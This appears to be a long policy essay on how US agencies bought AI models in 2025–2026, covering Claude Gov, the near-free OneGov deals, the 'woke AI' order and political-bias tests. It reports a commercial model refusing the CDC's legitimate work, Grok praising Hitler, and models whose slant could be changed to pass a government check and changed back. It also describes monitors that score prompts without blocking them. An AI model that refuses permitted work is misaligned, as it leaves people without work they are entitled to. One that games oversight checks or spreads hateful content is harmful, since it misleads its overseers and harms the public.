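The public record is much thinner in China than in the United States. Hegseth and Trump threatened Anthropic in posts and meetings that the company could describe, while the NDRC ended the Manus sale with a one-sentence statement. Some of this difference, however, exists because Anthropic refused and sued, which brought documents into court. When American telephone companies agreed to help the NSA in 2001, the public did not find out for four years. A fair comparison would look at companies that complied quietly in both countries, but outsiders can see little of that compliance.

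The Chinese and American systems differ more clearly in access to courts. Under Article 35 of China's Foreign Investment Law, a company can't appeal a security-review decision or challenge it in court. Anthropic sued over its exclusion and won one of its two cases. Zhou nevertheless considers China's review broadly comparable to that of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which examines foreign takeovers. He has a point on the merits, because American courts can't review a president's decision to block a deal on national security grounds.

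In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, that the government must show a buyer the unclassified evidence and let it reply. TikTok lost its case but received a reasoned judgment from the Supreme Court. Chambers suggests that Chinese companies make their case in private talks before a decision, and that the Manus order probably followed the failure of such talks. That is plausible, but neither side has published an account of any talks.

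Criticising the government is risky in both countries. A federal judge found that the US government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and the company kept criticising the government while it sued. In China, Alibaba co-founder Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Days later they halted the stock market listing of his payments company, Ant, and he largely disappeared from public view for months. The authorities gave regulatory reasons for the halt, but other founders almost certainly noticed how soon it followed the speech.

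No leading Chinese AI developer has publicly objected to the travel limits or the chip guidance. Some founders may well support them, since they too want to keep their engineers and reduce their dependence on American suppliers. Their silence is poor evidence either way, because a founder who disagreed would have good reason to say nothing.

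## 2024 to 2025: models built for government and sold for a dollar

Beijing's content rules shape the model every Chinese user gets, whereas US intelligence and defence agencies got their own versions, with fewer limits than the public's. US civilian agencies mostly got the products businesses buy, and from August 2025 they paid almost nothing for them. Anthropic's government versions are the best documented because the company had to explain them in court.

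### Claude Gov

A government-only model is a version of a model that a developer trains or configures for government customers. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security work. Anthropic announced the models that June, saying that it had drawn on feedback from its government customers and that only people working in classified environments could use them. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites a person familiar with the models who said they could run on top-secret systems.

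Anthropic said its Claude Gov models performed better on intelligence documents, cybersecurity data, and languages and dialects that matter to the agencies, and that they "refuse less" when handling classified information. Refusing is reasonable when a member of the public pastes a secret document into a chatbot, because somebody has probably leaked it, but intelligence analysts handle such documents all day. Anthropic also said Claude Gov had gone through the same safety testing as its other models. It published no results with the announcement, and a model trained to refuse less could score differently on the same tests.

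The US District Court for the Northern District of California, relying on evidence the government did not dispute, described three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude: the model's training, real-time safeguards and a usage policy. Claude Gov appears to keep the training, apart from the change on classified material. In place of the real-time safeguards, it has only the monitor, which scores prompts without blocking them. Military users still have a usage policy, but it is looser, and the court described it as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

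A company can train a model to refuse requests and still be unable to enforce its own rules. A surveillance programme, for example, would reach the model as thousands of small requests, such as matching an address to a phone number. A single request might not show whether the person is American or how many other people the agency is looking up. Training works better against requests that are plainly wrong in themselves. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance concerned scale and nationality, so it depended on the Pentagon's honesty. The company's lack of control later helped it in court, because a supplier that can't reach a model after delivery can't sabotage it during an operation.

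### What the other companies called a government version

In January 2025, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov, a version of ChatGPT that agencies could run in their own Microsoft cloud, where they could manage security themselves. Seven months later, it made federal agencies a much larger offer, this time for ChatGPT Enterprise, the product it sells to companies.

According to the General Services Administration (GSA, 2025), which buys goods and services for other federal agencies, Google's Gemini for Government package includes enterprise search, image and video generation, the research tool NotebookLM, ready-made AI agents, and a way for officials to build their own. Google added security features such as identity management and threat protection.

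xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, supplied its ordinary models of the time, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, for Grok for Government and promised engineers to help agencies install them. GSA (2025) described an "upgrade path" to subscriptions that met federal security standards and allowed heavier use, which suggests that the cheap version was a limited trial.

GSA's descriptions mention no separately trained model from Google or xAI. For these two companies, "for Government" seems to refer to the bundled features, hosting and security paperwork. Anthropic's Claude Gov is a set of models for classified work, while its Claude for Government is a product for unclassified work. The court apparently confused the two when it wrote that GSA had arranged to deliver Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

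Companies put much of their effort into security paperwork. Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), the government checks a cloud service against standard security controls and authorises it at a low, moderate or high level, depending on how much harm a breach could do. The Pentagon adds its own impact levels. Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive unclassified information, and level 6 covers information classified as Secret. Claude's June 2025 clearance covered FedRAMP High and levels 4 and 5. These authorisations concern whether outsiders can get at the government's data, not what officials may do with the model, so a company can pass every check and still have no protection for its usage restrictions.

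### The health agency that got refusals

In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, was using the general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The court did not describe the prompts, but they were most likely about dangerous pathogens. A disease agency routinely asks about these, and AI companies design their public models to be cautious with such questions.

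Anthropic said that once it learned of the problem, it worked promptly with its partners and the government to let the agency use the model in a way that suited its mission. But in an email exchange with the Pentagon that began on 4 December 2025, Anthropic still described the issue as "now almost resolved".

Government lawyers cited the incident repeatedly in the 2026 lawsuit. It supports a modest complaint, because a limit designed for the public interfered with legitimate work and the agency could not remove it. But the court found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or carelessly, or that the agency was unhappy with the solution. The episode is also a good argument for government-only versions, because a company that sells one model to everybody must either refuse epidemiologists or answer the same questions from strangers.

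### The Pentagon's awards of July 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s GSA seals major Google contract offering Gemini AI to agencies*. Anthropic's agreement covered integrating AI across the department.

Anthropic presented its agreement as part of its wider business with government. A week earlier, it had announced that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, would give more than 10,000 scientists and other staff access to Claude for work including nuclear deterrence and materials science.

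Choosing four suppliers at once let the Pentagon compare them and turn to the others if one became difficult. Hegseth used this leverage seven months later, when he told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. The awards made each company a Pentagon supplier but probably weakened its bargaining power.

### One dollar, forty-seven cents, forty-two cents

On the civilian side, GSA began a programme called OneGov in 2025 to negotiate a single price for the whole government with each product's maker. Agencies had previously bought separately through resellers. GSA (2025) announced the first of the nearly free AI deals, with OpenAI, on 6 August, and invited other American companies to "follow OpenAI's lead". Anthropic followed within six days, Google within 15 and xAI within two months.

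| Company | Product | First price | First term | Open to | Price in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | One year; ended 30 September 2026 | Federal executive branch | 50% off usage until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | $1 per agency | Up to one year; extended to 31 October 2026 | All three federal branches | 40% off usage until January 2029 |
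| Google | Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | One year; extended twice | Federal agencies | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| xAI | Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast | $0.42 per agency | 18 months | Federal agencies | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |

The last column comes from GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list that uses "SI", for super intelligence, as the administration's new name for AI. The same list offers Perplexity, an AI search product, for $0.25 per agency. SlashGear's *US Government Signs Deal To Use Elon Musk's Grok AI* noted that Meta charged nothing, though anyone can download Meta's models free. An agency could have bought all five paid products for $3.14.

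A presidential order of July 2025 also required agencies to buy only models that met its tests of political neutrality.

Under OneGov, an agency with 1,000 employees could get ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for one dollar. The size of the discount depends on what the agency would otherwise have paid. OpenAI does not publish a price, but Maginative's *OpenAI Is Offering ChatGPT Enterprise to the Entire Federal Government for $1* put the usual one at around $60 per user per month, or about $720,000 a year for this agency. The Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* reported that the government had previously contracted for $191 per user per year, or $191,000.

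This uncertainty also affects the government's savings claims. GSA (2026) estimated savings of about $1.4 billion from AI agreements covering roughly 3.5 million federal employees. That is about $400 per employee, which lies between the two prices above. GSA's announcement did not explain the calculation. In May, a GSA official had said that a similar figure, 3.4 million, described "availability". Many of those employees may never have opened the software, and their agencies would be unlikely to have bought it for all of them at full price.

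### Why the companies charged so little

The simplest explanation for the $1 offers is market entry. Constellation Research's *Anthropic matches OpenAI $1 deal for US government* (2025) described them as a bet that nearly free access would lead to profitable contracts later. At the old price of $191 a year, licences for 3.5 million federal employees would bring in about $670 million annually, before any sales to states and cities. GSA had its own reason for wanting a trial period. Laura Stanton, who runs its purchasing service, said agencies had asked to try new technology before committing to a lengthy acquisition. A cheap trial is a reasonable response, particularly for a product few officials had used at work.

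The companies also wanted goodwill from an administration that was deciding how to regulate them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was proud to be "delivering on President Trump's AI Action Plan", and Musk thanked the president by name. Google's price of 47 cents presumably refers to Trump being the 47th president. The statements from Amodei and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not mention Trump. If Anthropic hoped its offer would bring political protection, it got very little, because Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products about six months later.

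Lock-in is the most worrying explanation, and Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, has made the fullest case for it. In a March 2026 paper quoted in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), she argued that the real costs come later, as dependence and weaker negotiating power. Her concern is "behavioral lock-in," in which people set up projects, get used to one tool and don't want to start again, rather than being trapped by the technology itself. She said she would weep if she had to delete her own Claude account. Staff may also turn to unapproved tools if their agency withdraws a popular one. In a Thomson Reuters survey, 27 percent of government professionals said they already used unapproved tools.

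A company could have all of these reasons at once. A supplier that enters a market by selling below cost needs some customers to stay when the price goes up, whether because they like the product or because switching is inconvenient.

### Gifts, competition and dependence

A dollar for a year's software looks like a gift. Federal law generally bars agencies from accepting voluntary services, partly to stop suppliers from claiming payment that Congress never funded, and charging a nominal price avoids that problem. It does less to address the ethical concern that companies were giving something valuable to a government whose favour they needed. The best reply to that concern is that GSA published the terms and accepted offers from all the main American developers, so none gained an advantage over the others from its discount, though the companies as a group may still have gained some favour.

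The objection about competition is that some companies could not afford to take part. Every question an official asks a chatbot uses computing power, and few start-ups could supply it to millions of people for almost nothing. American procurement rules warn against below-cost offers from suppliers who expect to recover the money later. GSA replies that the deals increased competition, which seems right among the large developers, since an agency could test several products side by side for a few dollars. But the deals did little to help smaller suppliers that had good products and could not afford to give them away.

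GSA also signed an agreement with xAI despite strong objections to its model, Grok. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". More than 30 advocacy groups urged the White House budget office to keep the model out of federal systems, and Democratic lawmakers questioned GSA about it, as Fortune (2025) reported. The xAI agreement came later than the other three, after reported delays, but had the lowest price and the longest term of the four.

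The evidence about dependence is mixed. When Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude on 27 February 2026, the federal personnel office blocked it the same day, and Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. Agencies could evidently give up a chatbot quickly when they had to, and it must have helped that its competitors were available for a dollar or less. But the Department of Health and Human Services, the CDC's parent, announced that it was disabling its enterprise version of Claude that spring, then in October announced plans to buy Claude models through a sole-source contract, one without competing bids, according to a Nextgov report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026). That is roughly what Tillipman feared, though the department may simply have decided that Claude was the best model for the job, and its reasons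 would matter more than the form of the contract.

### What happened when the deals ran out

The agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all due to end on 30 September 2026. As of August, GSA had announced no replacements, and Google's reseller warned on its page that customers would have to renew at a per-user price. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, had told FedScoop the previous December that he did not expect the price to stay at a dollar, but expected the companies to justify the new price with figures on actual use.

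OpenAI settled first. From 1 October it gave agencies 50 percent off tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies bill for use, in a 27-month deal with no minimum order. It also waived a monthly licence fee of $15 per user, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, and opened the offer to state, local and tribal governments, which it said would extend access to about 23 million people.

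Anthropic first extended its old offer by a month. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) described that offer as $1 per user, although GSA had announced it as $1 per agency. For an agency of 1,000 people, the difference would be $999 a year, which is small compared with any commercial price. On 27 October, while the Pentagon's blacklisting was still in force, Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) announced a 40 percent discount on tokens, with no minimum spending. The company reported that about 500 federal, state and local organisations used Claude and that use across federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year. It did not publish the starting figure, so the growth may have been from a low base.

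Google kept its price of 47 cents, extending the deal to mid-November and then to the end of February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). Google may be hoping to win over agencies that now have to pay for ChatGPT and Claude.

Tillipman had predicted that the government's bargaining power "will not survive renewal", but so far the government has kept some of it. Two suppliers agreed to discounts of 40 and 50 percent for more than two years, without requiring the government to buy anything. However, the companies set the prices being discounted, and an agency that used to pay a dollar now pays for everything it uses. If each of the 1,000 employees in the earlier example uses $20 worth of ChatGPT a month at the standard price, the agency's annual bill rises from $1 to $120,000, even with the 50 percent discount. The bill is also hard to budget for, since a few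 heavy users can account for much of it, as analysts at the research firms Gartner and Forrester have warned.

The new prices also give a company more to lose when it refuses a demand. In February 2026 Anthropic had almost no OneGov licence revenue at risk, because customers under that deal had paid a dollar. A company that bills for every token earns more as officials come to rely on its model, and it would lose that income if the president ordered another cutoff.

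## July 2025 to 2026: the US order against "woke AI" and the companies' answers

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It directs agency heads, including those whose agencies paid a dollar for ChatGPT, to buy only large language models built in accordance with two "Unbiased AI Principles". The order applies only to what the government buys and has no question banks or pass marks, whereas China's content rules include both and apply to every public chatbot.

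### What the order requires

The first principle, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

The second is "ideological neutrality". A model must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into its outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

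Trump told his budget office to let companies satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before every conversation), its specifications or its test results. A company could therefore keep a slant in its model as long as it disclosed the slant. The truth-seeking principle has no such exception.

All the order's examples of bias come from one side of American politics. One model, Google's Gemini in February 2024, changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures. Another would not make images celebrating the achievements of white people, and a third answered that a user should not "misgender" somebody even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. These are fair complaints, and a government has good reason not to buy software that gets history wrong. But the order's definition of DEI also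 includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which are subjects of academic research. A model that accurately summarised that research might satisfy the first principle and look suspect under the second.

The penalty is modest. The vendor pays the cost of removing the model if an agency ends the contract because the vendor broke its terms and did not fix the problem within a reasonable period. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private marketplace. But Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that at the signing he encouraged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism in our technology".

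### From the order to contract terms

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued its instructions on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats both principles but omits the words "such as DEI". The memo covers every new purchase of a language model. Agencies must also amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. National security systems are exempt, although OMB encouraged agencies to apply the principles there too.

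Every vendor has to supply four things:

- its acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, known risks and test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

The large developers already published most of this. An agency may ask for more, especially for a chatbot the public will use. It can request the system prompt, a description of what the filters block, and details of any training done abroad or any change made to satisfy a foreign government. It can also ask for the results of bias tests, which OMB suggests running with pairs of prompts on political topics. OMB did not set its own test or a passing score.

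OMB told agencies to label these requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that a vendor who refuses to correct a violation is in default. The label also matters under the False Claims Act, because a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim about something material to payment can owe three times the government's loss. A careful lawyer would therefore advise a company to promise as little as possible about neutrality. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement rules, and the memo lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

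The AI policy researcher Hickok (2026) objected in Lawfare that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and barely touches existing contracts. She is right about both, but the alternative to self-evaluation is a government test of political opinions. GSA's draft contract clause of March 2026, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), is an example of what this might involve. It would let the government test a deployed system at any time for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content". GSA would not have to show the company the questions or the method, and could suspend a product that failed.

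The same draft went well beyond neutrality by giving the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barring AI systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies. GSA released the draft on 6 March, a week after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The clause would have extended the Pentagon's "any lawful use" demand to civilian agencies.

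GSA published a second draft in June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, found it stricter than the first on neutrality, though it no longer mentioned DEI. The draft would have required contractors to ensure that a model was truthful and nonpartisan, and barred them from introducing a slant through training data, fine-tuning or system prompts.

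BSA, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wrote to GSA that no developer can guarantee perfect accuracy because language models produce probable answers. It asked GSA to require commercially reasonable efforts instead, the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

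GSA largely gave way in the clause it issued on 28 September, which took effect on 19 October. Contractors need only make "reasonable efforts" to have a model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The clause drops the ban on partisan judgments, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that a vendor's liability for removal costs can't exceed 25 percent of the affected order. OpenAI would owe at most $30,000 in the earlier example of an agency that spends $120,000 a year on ChatGPT, and the limit on an agency's 47-cent order for Gemini would be about 12 cents.

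The government kept its right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" and gained the right to suspend a model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who had warned about lock-in, greeted the final version with "Hallelujah", as Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’*, but Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worried that officials could call content ideological as a way of refusing to work with a company.

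The Pentagon's stricter guidance of 20 October describes compliance with the order and the OMB memo as mandatory and gives contracting officers ready-made language based on both principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A contractor that receives a written notice about a suspect output has 15 business days to respond, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. A developer may now face stricter neutrality terms when selling a model to the Army than when selling the same model through GSA. No agency has announced that it ended a contract over either set of terms.

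### What the companies changed

OpenAI was the first to publish a bias test, on 9 October 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative wording. On immigration, the neutral question was about the border's role in security, humanitarian matters and the economy, and the charged conservative one began by claiming that the country was "being invaded".

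OpenAI's own GPT-5 thinking model graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, on five faults:

- dismissing the user's view;
- amplifying the user's view;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side only;
- refusing without a good reason.

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

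OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. The share is low mainly because few people ask about politics. At the 2.5 billion prompts a day that OpenAI reported in the summer of 2025, that rate would mean up to 250,000 biased answers a day.

OpenAI's model did change, but the order can't have caused much of the change. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, two weeks after Trump signed the order, so its training must have been nearly finished when he signed. The principle behind the test, "Seeking the Truth Together" in OpenAI's public Model Spec, dates from February 2025. The order may well have encouraged OpenAI to publish the test, because Trump had named evaluations as one way for a company to show compliance.

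Anthropic followed on 13 November with *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The company said that since early 2024 it had trained its models on character traits such as answering so that nobody could identify Claude as liberal or conservative, and that it had reported bias results for each new model since February 2025. The new steps were an automated version of its test, released for anyone to use, and a recent update to the Claude.ai system prompt to ask for balance. Customers who build their own products on Claude don't get that prompt, so an agency might see no difference.

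The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* treats all this as an effort to align Claude with current political demands. The dates support that reading of the publicity, and perhaps of the prompt, but not of the training. Anthropic had reason to want the publicity. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had publicly attacked the company the month before, and Fortune (2025) described Anthropic as under more pressure than its rivals.

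Meta also changed its model before the order. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left and that it was trying to correct this. It reported that refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7 percent to below 2 percent. In August it appointed Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, as an adviser on political bias. The appointment was part of the settlement of a lawsuit Starbuck had brought because Meta's chatbot falsely linked him to the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Meta said his involvement had led to improvements but did not publish what it had changed on his advice. Without such evidence, the appointment counts as messaging, and the lawsuit explains it better than the order does.

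Google had made its main correction 17 months before the order. Within days of the Gemini pictures appearing in February 2024, it stopped the model from generating images of people. It explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for cases where a range made no sense. Since 2024, it had also kept its Gemini app from answering many questions about elections. Google seems to have responded to the order itself with little more than a sales agreement, and it did not publish a political-bias test like OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

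xAI had the least to announce, because Elon Musk had marketed its Grok models from the start as an alternative to "woke" AI. The company did change Grok in the summer of 2025, both before and after the scandal over its antisemitic posts, but always for its own reasons.

### What one paired-prompt test measures

Anthropic's test has the most transparent design, and the prompt pairs OMB suggests are similar. Anthropic illustrates the method with Democratic and Republican health policy. One user might ask a model for a persuasive essay in favour of the Democrats' approach, and another might ask for the same essay in favour of the Republicans'.

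The model answers each request separately. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then judges whether the two answers are equally helpful, with similar depth and evidence. If the first user gets three detailed paragraphs and the second gets a few bullet points, the pair scores low on even-handedness. The grader also checks whether each answer acknowledges the opposing case and whether the model refused. Anthropic averaged the results over 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task.

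| Model | Tested with a system prompt | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 97% | 31% or less | Under 9% |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | No | 89% | 31% or less | Under 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic acknowledged that the top four models are too close to rank. GPT-5 may have done worse partly because Anthropic tested it without a system prompt, and having one can make a noticeable difference. However, Gemini came first without one.

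The score measures symmetry, so two equally misleading essays would pass. Symmetry can conflict with the order's first principle. If one user asks for an essay arguing that the 2020 presidential election was stolen and another asks for the opposite, a truthful model shouldn't give both equally strong evidence.

An average can also hide consistent failure on particular topics. All pairs count equally, so a model that failed every pair on ten topics, such as abortion and guns, and passed everything else would still score about 93 percent, one point below Sonnet 4.5. The test covers mostly American politics and only one answer at a time, so it can't detect a model that drifts towards the user's opinion over a long conversation.

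The choice of grader matters somewhat. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgments on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another only 85 percent of the time. But models trained on similar text may share blind spots, which would make their agreement weak evidence that the judgments are right. The graders disagreed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and people disagreed about it, while Claude marked such pairs down. Llama's score of 66 percent therefore depends partly on whether such an evasive answer counts as bias.

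### What outside studies found

Independent researchers have mostly studied which way models' ordinary answers lean. The Stanford Graduate School of Business described a 2025 study in which the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors had more than 10,000 Americans, including Democrats and Republicans, rate answers from popular models. The raters overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular ones, and even xAI's models were rated left of centre. The researchers also found that a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral and more trusted. This suggests that much of the slant is easy to remove. It also means that a company could change a model's instructions to pass a government check and change them back afterwards.

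In 2026 the Washington Post examined newer models on about 29 sensitive issues. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on almost all of them, as 商傳媒 relayed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave only a left-leaning view 43 percent of the time, both sides 47 percent of the time, and never only a right-leaning view. These results and the scores in the nineties on Anthropic's test can both be right, because a model may write equally good essays for either side on request and still favour one side when the user requests neither. The Post's results therefore support Trump's complaint about left-leaning models, and the companies' own figures tend to obscure this evidence.

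In 2025, The New York Times tested how easily an owner can change a model's political slant by putting 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok. By July, xAI's changes to the system prompt had shifted the answers to the right on more than half of the questions.

### Grok and the question of equal treatment

In early July 2025 xAI instructed Grok, in a system prompt it published online, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July the version of Grok that replies to posts on Musk's social network X praised Hitler and made the other remarks already described. xAI apologised and removed the instructions it blamed. It said that outdated code had made Grok echo the X posts it was answering, including extremist ones, for about 16 hours. Around the same time, users of the new Grok 4 noticed that it searched for Musk's opinions before answering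 questions about subjects such as immigration and abortion. xAI corrected this too.

The Pentagon announced its agreement with xAI on 14 July, nine days before Trump signed the order. xAI's 42-cent deal with GSA followed in September. WIRED reported that GSA had dropped xAI from its plans after Grok's Hitler posts, until staff were told in an internal email that the White House had instructed the agency to restore it as soon as possible. In December the Pentagon announced that it would add Grok to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform.

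Buying Grok did not violate the letter of the order. The posts came two weeks before Trump signed it, xAI fixed the fault within days, and agencies did not have to put the principles into contracts until December. GSA was buying Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, not the bot that replied to users on X. xAI could also claim some compliance with the neutrality principle, since the instruction about politically incorrect claims was public. Grok 4 scored 96 percent on Anthropic's test, which is some evidence that the underlying model treated both sides alike.

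The advocacy groups that asked OMB to bar Grok had a good argument, because a model that praises Hitler is hardly truth-seeking. The order relied on old, corrected failures, including the Gemini pictures from February 2024, which Google had dealt with long before Trump cited them. If that failure was serious enough to justify a presidential order in July 2025, Grok's failure, two weeks before Trump signed, was serious enough to justify delaying a purchase, or at least publicly explaining why it went ahead. OMB's required disclosures would not have caught Grok's failure, because it came from a change to instructions and code on one service.

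Washington's treatment of Anthropic also suggests that a company's standing with the White House mattered more than its model's behaviour. In February 2026 Trump called Anthropic a radical-left, "woke" company, though Claude's even-handedness score was within two points of Grok's. His quarrel with Anthropic was about military use, so the label had little to do with what the model wrote. This does not prove that officials would apply the contract terms unevenly, because they have not yet publicly applied them to any company.

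### What the Constitution allows a buyer to demand

The government has wide freedom when it spends its own money. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) the Supreme Court let it fund family-planning clinics on condition that they did not counsel patients about abortion within the funded programme. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998) the Court upheld a law telling officials to consider "general standards of decency" when they awarded arts grants, and accepted vaguer language in that law than it would in a criminal statute. On this reasoning an agency may refuse a chatbot that promotes DEI, much as it decides what to print in its own leaflets, and it need not define "ideological dogmas" precisely.

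Courts have limited the government's power to use funding to control a recipient's other speech. Congress required groups that took federal funds to fight HIV abroad to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court struck down that requirement. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished conditions that define the programme the government is paying for from conditions that regulate a recipient's speech outside it. The requirement was unconstitutional even though the groups could decline the money, because accepting it meant giving up their freedom to speak.

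Two other cases protect suppliers more directly. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court held that the First Amendment protects a contractor, in that case a rubbish haulier, from losing public work for criticising officials, though courts must weigh the contractor's speech against the government's interests as a customer. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), it held unanimously that officials may try to persuade private companies to suppress speech but may not coerce them into doing so.

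Much therefore depends on the meaning of the order's phrase "developed in accordance with". A developer typically trains one general-purpose model for all its customers. If the phrase governs that training, a condition on federal sales changes the answers that the public gets, which comes close to what the Court rejected in the HIV case. If it governs only what officials see on government systems, a company can comply with a separate system prompt or a government-only model, and the condition is probably lawful under *Rust*. Later wording is mixed. OMB allows companies to show compliance at the level of the model, the surrounding system or the application, which favours the narrower reading. GSA's final clause asks for reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" a model, which still includes training.

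The order's text gives the administration a strong defence. Trump disclaimed any wish to regulate the private market, told OMB to leave companies latitude, and let them comply with the neutrality principle through disclosure. Under the order, a company may still sell the public any chatbot it likes. The defence is weaker against a charge of viewpoint discrimination, because the order uses one side's ideas as its example of dogma. Trump's call for every American company to reject "Marxism" in its technology was lawful persuasion under *Vullo* so long as no official attached a threat to it. The administration would have a weaker defence if an agency cancelled a contract over a company's public chatbot or its executives' opinions. Anthropic won its California case in 2026 on a retaliation claim of that sort, though the speech concerned military use and surveillance.

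A court would also have to decide whether a model's answers are the company's speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as protected expression, and Anthropic's list of character traits looks like a comparable editorial choice. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that the answer might differ if a company leaves such choices to an AI. In May 2025, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

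No leading developer has taken these questions to court. Commenting on GSA's drafts got the companies much of what they could have won in a lawsuit. A developer that sued would also have had to publicly defend its right to sell the government a biased chatbot.

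## Autumn 2025 to February 2026: Anthropic and the Pentagon negotiate over two limits

While Anthropic was preparing its test for political bias in autumn 2025, it was negotiating with the Pentagon over what the military could do with Claude. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, argued over this largely by email. *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) reports that their messages became public on 30 June 2026 through a filing in one of Anthropic's lawsuits.

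### The demand for "all lawful uses"

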